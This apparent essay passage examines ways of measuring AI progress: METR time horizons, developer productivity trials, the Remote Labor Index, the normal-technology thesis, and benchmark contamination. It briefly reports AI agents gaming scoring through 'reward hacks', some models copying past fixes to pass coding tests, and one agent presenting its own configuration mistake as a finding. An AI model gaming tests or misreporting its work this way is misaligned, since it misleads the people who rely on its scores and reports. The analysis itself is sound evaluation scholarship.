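METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they do the task as fast as they can. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average would be two and a half. If nobody has completed the task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length. The professionals have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

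Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. Reviewers check for "reward hacks", in which the agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

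Here *t* is the time people need for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble many others.

Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any probability of success *p*:

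$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has an *h* of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6. For 80% success, the bracket is 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, and multiplying by 12 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. For 95% success, the bracket is 0.053 and the horizon is about 5 minutes.

### Is half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus objects that a system which succeeds half the time is too unreliable for most real uses. By the formula, an employer who needs 95% success can give the imaginary "12-hour" model only tasks that take people about 5 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, largely agrees. In a list of common misreadings written for METR, he says that some tasks are not worth automating below 98% reliability. At that level the model's horizon would be about one minute.

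METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. If *β* stays constant, every horizon remains a fixed fraction of *h*, so they all double together. The 5-minute horizon would then reach a full working day after six or seven doublings. On this view, Marcus is right about what people can delegate today, but his objection implies only a delay before they can delegate more.

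The evidence for this answer is thin, because METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. Kwa says they are therefore not fully independent, and that nobody can estimate a 99% horizon from the current tasks. That would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

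The 5-minute figure may also be too pessimistic. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by falling more gently everywhere. In a March 2026 analysis, METR refitted the curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model was credited with more successes.

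It also matters whether users can predict the failures. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an employer could tell in advance which tasks the agent would always complete, a 50% success rate overall would not be much of a problem.

### How fast the horizon has grown

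The table shows some of METR's estimates. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, and a later correction lowered some of them slightly.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
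| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR originally found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold each year. The doubling time has since shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 (sevenfold growth each year) and 89 days for models since 2024.

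Some doublings of AI's time horizon may be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

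The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so progress in those two years probably looked faster than it was. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth since then. A year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.6 had a horizon about twelve times as long.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had few for Opus 4.6. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, so the top of the model's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task it attempted. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it noted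 on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR was also least certain about the lengths of the long tasks it did have. It believed 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them. The other lengths were estimates, mostly because timing people on long tasks takes so much work. Timing three experts on each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the tasks could become too easy to measure new models before the experts had finished.

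METR published a new suite with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to Astra's roughly 40 in September is close to that rate. But METR extended its suite to longer tasks partly by estimating most of the human completion times instead of measuring them.

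The new suite also has tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff, who judged the designs, found none of them useful. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR has too few of these tasks to draw a trend, and METR researcher Matt Putz says that work requiring judgment is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

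Tao and Marcus both attribute AI's success in mathematics partly to computers' ability to check proofs. METR's main time-horizon trend also comes from tasks whose results a computer can check, so it can't show how fast AI is improving at other work. This is a serious gap for anyone who treats the time horizon as a measure of progress toward general AI.

### What METR says against its own measure

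Much of the best criticism of the time horizon comes from METR. The horizon measures how much human work a task represents, but the first misreading on Kwa's list is that it measures how long an AI can work by itself. An AI is usually several times faster than a person at the tasks it completes. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem are therefore not a time horizon. METR could not easily convert that achievement into one either, because no person had solved the problem, so there was no human time to measure.

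Kwa also thinks readers treat the numbers as more precise than they are. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and he writes that he has "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. He warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate. METR studies that question separately, including in a trial with software developers.

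In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. Its code had included regularization, a penalty that statisticians often use to discourage extreme values when they fit a curve. The penalty applied to large values of *β* and made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models. They pass most of their tasks, so nearly all their data are on the upper part of the curve, and a curve that slopes down more gently from there reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models. Removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

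A 20% cut in a model's horizon is only about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023. People who follow the trend can therefore tolerate errors that would ruin a comparison between two rival models. Even if a horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the model reached that level only one doubling period earlier or later than the chart shows.

After finding the mistake, METR looked for others, and most of the reasonable changes it tried would lower the 50% horizons of recent models further. Apart from the choice of tasks, the largest problem it found was noise in the task lengths. About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably ranked that high partly because someone overestimated their length. Correcting for this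 might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

An outside check supports METR's confidence in the trend but not in the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

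The trend would be wrong if METR's errors grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the most skilled people had worked on the hardest tasks. If they had, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true trend would be steeper than METR's. If researchers instead overestimate the length of long tasks that nobody has timed, the true trend would be flatter. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

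### A few tasks, mostly software

With so few long tasks, results on a handful of them can greatly change a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model succeeded in roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed everything between two and four hours. METR had only six samples in that range, mostly from cybersecurity contests. AI companies may deliberately hold back on training models to hack, so the failures may have reflected company policy more than task length.

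In a similar case with the opposite result, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7 when METR excluded the 15% of tasks that are public. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR believes the high scores are legitimate and sees the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

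Training could inflate the horizon even if the tasks stay secret. Companies train models on exercises that a program can grade, and METR's tasks are of this kind. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard.

Critics also point out that the tasks are mostly software. METR agrees, and in a follow-up study it measured horizons in other fields. They were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, a task's length does not always predict how hard it is for a model. OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success on a set of paid freelance programming jobs, although the expensive jobs presumably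 take longer, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

METR replies that horizons in other fields start from different levels but show similar exponential growth. If that is right, a field where the horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind, or about two years at the rate since 2023. The reply would be wrong if some important kind of work improved much more slowly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80% horizon on this real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend to comparable models give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

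Those multiples are less certain than they look, because the extrapolations convert scores on a different index into hours, which may add errors. METR's warnings about messy tasks would also lead one to expect a large gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

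Naam's other, more damaging finding is that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR can accept that its tasks are easier than real work and still defend its growth rate, but it could not defend that rate if the horizon on real work kept growing more slowly. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this, but a few more years of the same records would be.

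### Where the trend leads

Even a perfectly measured trend would not show when general AI will arrive. If AGI can do any task a person can do, however long it takes, its success rate never drops below half, so its time horizon is infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. Some forecasters therefore expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point, but Kwa says there is little data on how sharply the trend would bend, and forecasts depend heavily on this.

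It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. All of METR's tasks were self-contained when Kwa wrote his list, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. He asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. The trend can't answer this because no task in the suite involved a conversation with a person. During a three-year project, an employee will probably learn that the client wants something different, and METR has not measured how well an AI would cope with that.

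## The view that progress should be judged by effects on real work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor judge progress by what happens when people put AI to use, because even an AI that could do a three-year project would change very little until someone used it for one. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects on the economy. They also argue that businesses and governments have no reason to change their plans if a company announces that it has built AGI.

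Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once the bomb had exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and its use helped end the war quickly. They expect that people won't be able to tell when AGI has arrived, and that it will have no immediate impact on the world. People did disagree in September 2026, when OpenAI's president and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the same score.

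### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, use "normal" to mean that AI will probably spread as electricity and the internet did, over decades and in several stages. They count both of those as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI will matter little. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each stage. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion is the spread of those products. It starts with early adoption, as when individuals build simple apps with AI, and continues with adaptation, as people and organisations change what they do.

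These stages move at different speeds. Suppose a company releases a model in March that reads X-rays better than radiologists do. Another firm may need a year to build a product that works with hospital records. Regulators then have to approve it, staff have to learn to use it, and each hospital has to decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. Releasing an even better model in April would do little to speed this up.

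The thesis does not depend on AI models no longer improving. Interest in it surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone persuaded by that disappointment might not quite understand the thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is not evidence against it. Benchmark scores therefore cannot confirm or refute the thesis, and the evidence has to come from people's work.

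Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a definition of AGI based on economically valuable work, like the one in OpenAI's charter, describes the state of the world more than an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. One could object that a surgeon without a licence may still be a good surgeon. They answer that nobody can imitate real work convincingly enough to find out in advance.

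### A trial that surprised the developers

The best-known evidence that a capable model may not be useful comes from METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

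The researchers measured the effect of AI as the percentage change in working time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

A negative value means that AI saved time. The developers expected an effect of −24% before starting and estimated −20% afterwards. The measured effect was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought it took 80 minutes with AI, but it took 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting −39% and machine-learning researchers −38%.

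Several earlier studies had found that AI raised productivity, but some measured it by counting lines of code or contributions. AI can increase both without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having developers define each task before the coin flip.

The developers were free to ignore the AI when they thought it wouldn't help, so someone who could tell when AI saves time should have lost little time by being allowed to use it. This suggests that the developers' misjudgment partly caused the slowdown and also kept them from noticing it.

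The trial was small, and its setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, the developers knew them very well, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say that AI may well be useful elsewhere, and that later models could speed up the same developers. The measured slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is still good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

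### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect on task time of −18% for the returning developers, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the new ones, the effect was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero.

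METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

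A developer might have ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI would reduce his total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If he kept the long task out of the study, METR would measure no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but says the data are "only very weak evidence" for how much faster developers had become. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, so it was hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

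The refusals don't prove that AI saves a lot of time, even though people were turning down paid work. The first trial showed that developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them, and some may simply enjoy using it. One of the original participants gave METR that reason when invited back.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on 30 November, participants spent eight hours speeding up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that a better model can make a real difference to its users, at least on one task with a clear measure of success. Because every participant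 had AI, the study can't show how much faster they were than people without it, which is what the first trial measured.

### Projects that clients paid for

Another way to study real work is to give AI jobs that people have already paid for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

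An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with a paid professional's work on the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026. Scale Labs has the newest scores on its leaderboard.

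| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

Opus 5.5 leads Astra by one project, so their order means little, but the growth from six projects to 51 is large. Some of that growth comes from better software around the models. For the July results, the testers let agents operate graphical programs, gave them up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. This seems fair, since anyone who wanted the work done would do the same. But the automation rate doesn't reflect cost. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, three quarters of the median price of hiring a person.

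The evaluators have to be people, at least for now. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while humans gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have shown was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software.

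The results also conflict with an assumption behind METR's time horizon, that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The models' success on these projects did not fall as human working time rose. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't report a time horizon. METR's trend may still hold for software, but these results are direct evidence against extending it to remote work in general.

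Nearly finished work counts as a failure in the automation rate. For example, an AI's floor plan that needs an hour of corrections fails, even though it might save an architect a day of work. So while the rate is a good measure of whether clients could do without professionals, it is a poor measure of how much AI could help professionals do their work.

### Leading a benchmark and helping a firm

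Astra solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's harness but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it also topped an index that combines many benchmarks, although Fable 5.1 was ahead of it on software. A firm that chose a model by overall rank might therefore get the wrong one for its programmers and find that neither could do its other work unaided.

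Epoch AI, which publishes the index, tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

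Astra's pilot experiment shows why 65% can be worth much less than it sounds. Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone at Epoch had to know enough to spot the mistake, and a firm without such a person might have been better off without the experiment.

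The value of a capability gain depends on the level the model starts from. Suppose a model improves from 40% to 65% of what an employer requires, and a person must still check everything and redo much of it. The employer may save some time or none. If a later model improves from 95% to 100%, the employer can hand over the whole task. The second gain is much smaller in percentage points but could matter far more to the employer.

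At Epoch, a modest AI capability has already changed how people work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step. Removing the task means the average score leaves out some of what AI does best, so it makes Epoch's work look slightly harder to automate than it is.

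A tool can also help individuals without helping their team as much. The review *Vibe Coding* (August 2026) describes automatically recorded data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers' gains had persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. If AI lets every programmer write more code but the same few colleagues must approve it, unreviewed code will pile up. The growth rates don't show whether the teams were worse off overall, because a small increase in output may outweigh a large percentage increase in a rare problem.

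Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to tasks that AI has not yet automated, and recent data from the freelance market partly fit this. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork published on 10 November 2026, found that demand shifted between kinds of work as AI use grew, and that clients combined tasks in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This doesn't show whether freelancers overall had more work or earned more, and both companies have an interest in positive findings.

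### Can effects give a warning?

The main objection to judging AI by its effects is that they appear too late to help predict what AI will do next, which requires knowing what it can do now. By the time productivity or employment statistics show a clear change, the model that caused it may be several years old, and much stronger ones may be in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AGI is not a milestone* that definitions based on impact give no way to anticipate where diffusion will lead, and that we can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. But they reply that capability scores don't predict effects well either, since effects depend so much on what people build with a model and what they allow it to do. And if diffusion is slow, people will have time to respond while the effects are still small.

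This reply is convincing for hospitals and law courts, but much less so where one organisation can use a model without waiting for anyone else. For example, an AI company can give its newest model to its own researchers before the public has heard of it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem and want early-warning systems for AI that improves itself. They doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, but say they could be wrong.

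In autumn 2026 METR carried out something close to such a check, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

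The objection therefore applies more to statistics on the whole economy than to measuring effects in general, because researchers can look first where effects should appear soonest. However, Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The evidence of an effect also consisted largely of better performance on tasks with clear answers, so some of the doubts about benchmarks as a guide to useful work also apply to this result.

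### What the results of 2026 have strained

METR's assessment challenges one part of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed several things that could hold back AI research even if AI did much of it, including costs, limited computing power, the need for real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This makes those limits look less likely to hold back research, although a year is a short time and a doubled pace is still far from the unlimited speed-up that Narayanan and Kapoor doubted.

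Recent evidence also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption, at least among programmers. In early 2025, fewer than half of METR's participants had ever used Cursor. By early 2026, METR was struggling to find developers who would do half their work without AI. Programmers can install a new tool themselves and quickly see whether the code runs, so programming is probably where early adoption is easiest. Even there, adaptation has been slower than adoption, judging by the growing burden of code review, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

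Their description of what AI agents can do has dated the most. In May 2025 they wrote that OpenAI's o3 could handle only tasks where errors had minor consequences, and could not operate independently in the real world. An agent working alone can now complete about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But they were describing one model, and their prediction about the economy did not depend on later models staying as weak.

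That prediction is harder to assess. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from 2026, suggests that the view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is right, it doesn't affect how fast a hospital can change its procedures. A more serious difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effect to take decades, so its absence in any particular year can't count against their prediction. In their guide, they even ask why they should state a view that is almost tautological, and answer that others hold the opposite one.

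Researchers could test the view sooner by measuring how long employers take to adopt capable models. For many kinds of task, they could record when a model first met the standard that employers set for staff, and when most employers handed the task over to AI. If the delay were typically ten years in medicine, law and government, Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim would be right. The claim would be false if the delay fell to a few months, even in fields where rules are strict and mistakes can do serious harm. A new model's capabilities would then be a much better guide to its effects than they believe.

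## How much a test score can show

The views described so far differ first on what a high test score shows about a system's intelligence or its effects on the economy. But a score can be a misleading measure even of how well a model does the tasks in the test.

### What a score depends on

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes a score as the joint result of the model, the test and its version, the harness, the computing budget, the judge and the date. The date matters partly because test makers correct questions and partly because newer models may have seen more of the questions in training.

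Even small choices in how a test is run can change a model's score. The Decoder reports tests in which the same model scored from 74% to 80%, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points. That is nearly twice the progress the best models made on this test in the six months to February 2026.

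The computing budget can affect a score as much. Astra's scores on ARC Prize's standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned. Costa cites research showing that a fixed budget can understate models' abilities or change their ranking. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that such differences make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark.

### Leaked answers and broken questions

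SWE-bench Verified is also the best-documented recent case of contamination. In each of its 500 problems, a model has to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source software project, and automated tests check the result. OpenAI created this version in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

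OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, in some cases. Google's model did so for one problem when told only its ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, although OpenAI checked for this.

The evidence from GPT-5.2's own work is more convincing. The tests for one problem required an "edit_only" parameter that the problem description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

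Some problems were almost impossible because their tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name would fail. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. A score well above 84% would have been a reason to suspect memorisation.

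OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, but OpenAI's reviewers identified this as the main fault in less than a tenth of the benchmark's tasks. Cheating may explain some of the other passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

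Training toward a test is harder to prove, because a company can do it without any leaked questions. Gemini 3's knowledge of ARC's colour code is a likely case, but Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether Google had deliberately trained the model on such puzzles. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that this can also be unintentional. When developers keep whichever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, their methods gradually become specialised for it.

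Testers can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a test of primary-school mathematics. But this check can miss training toward the test, because a model trained on thousands of similar questions will probably do well on the new ones too.

Faulty questions can also make AI look much less capable than it is, even when they hardly affect how models rank. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now gives error rates of 43% for the easier tiers and 40% for the hardest. A perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on the easier tiers, so a plateau near that score could have been mistaken for a limit of AI. After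 the correction, scores rose but the order of the models stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied (2026).

### Judges and human baselines

The same work can pass or fail depending on how it is judged. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers of software projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review solutions by AI models. They would have rejected many of the solutions that had passed the automated tests. Both judgments can be reasonable, because the tests check whether the code works, while a maintainer also has to maintain it afterwards. The projects supplied only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the newest models were from 2025.

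AI judges cause a similar problem. Costa cites an audit in which the same answers received different scores when researchers replaced the judge. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score people gave it. If testers used different judges for two models, readers could mistake the resulting difference in scores for progress.

A human baseline can mislead when it comes from the wrong people. Loru and colleagues, for example, compared AI models' criteria for judging news sites with those of untrained volunteers rather than professionals.

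The choice of which person to compare an AI with matters even within the same group. Suppose the second-best player on an ARC-AGI-3 level needs 10 actions and the median player needs 14. The score is the square of the ratio of human to AI actions, so an AI that uses 20 actions scores 25% against the second-best player and 49% against the median player. ARC Prize had good reasons for switching from the second-best player to the median, but the switch would nearly double this AI's score without any change in how it played.

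Costa wants testers who compare a machine with people to state who took part and how expert they were, give participants the same tools and time as the machine, and report whom they excluded. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

A test with sound questions and a good judge may still measure the wrong thing. This is the problem of construct validity. For example, a test called BBQ is supposed to measure social bias with questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning.

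*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) investigated such problems by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A company that reports higher BBQ accuracy may therefore have built a model that reasons better but is no less biased. The paper adds that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent announcements of commercial models.

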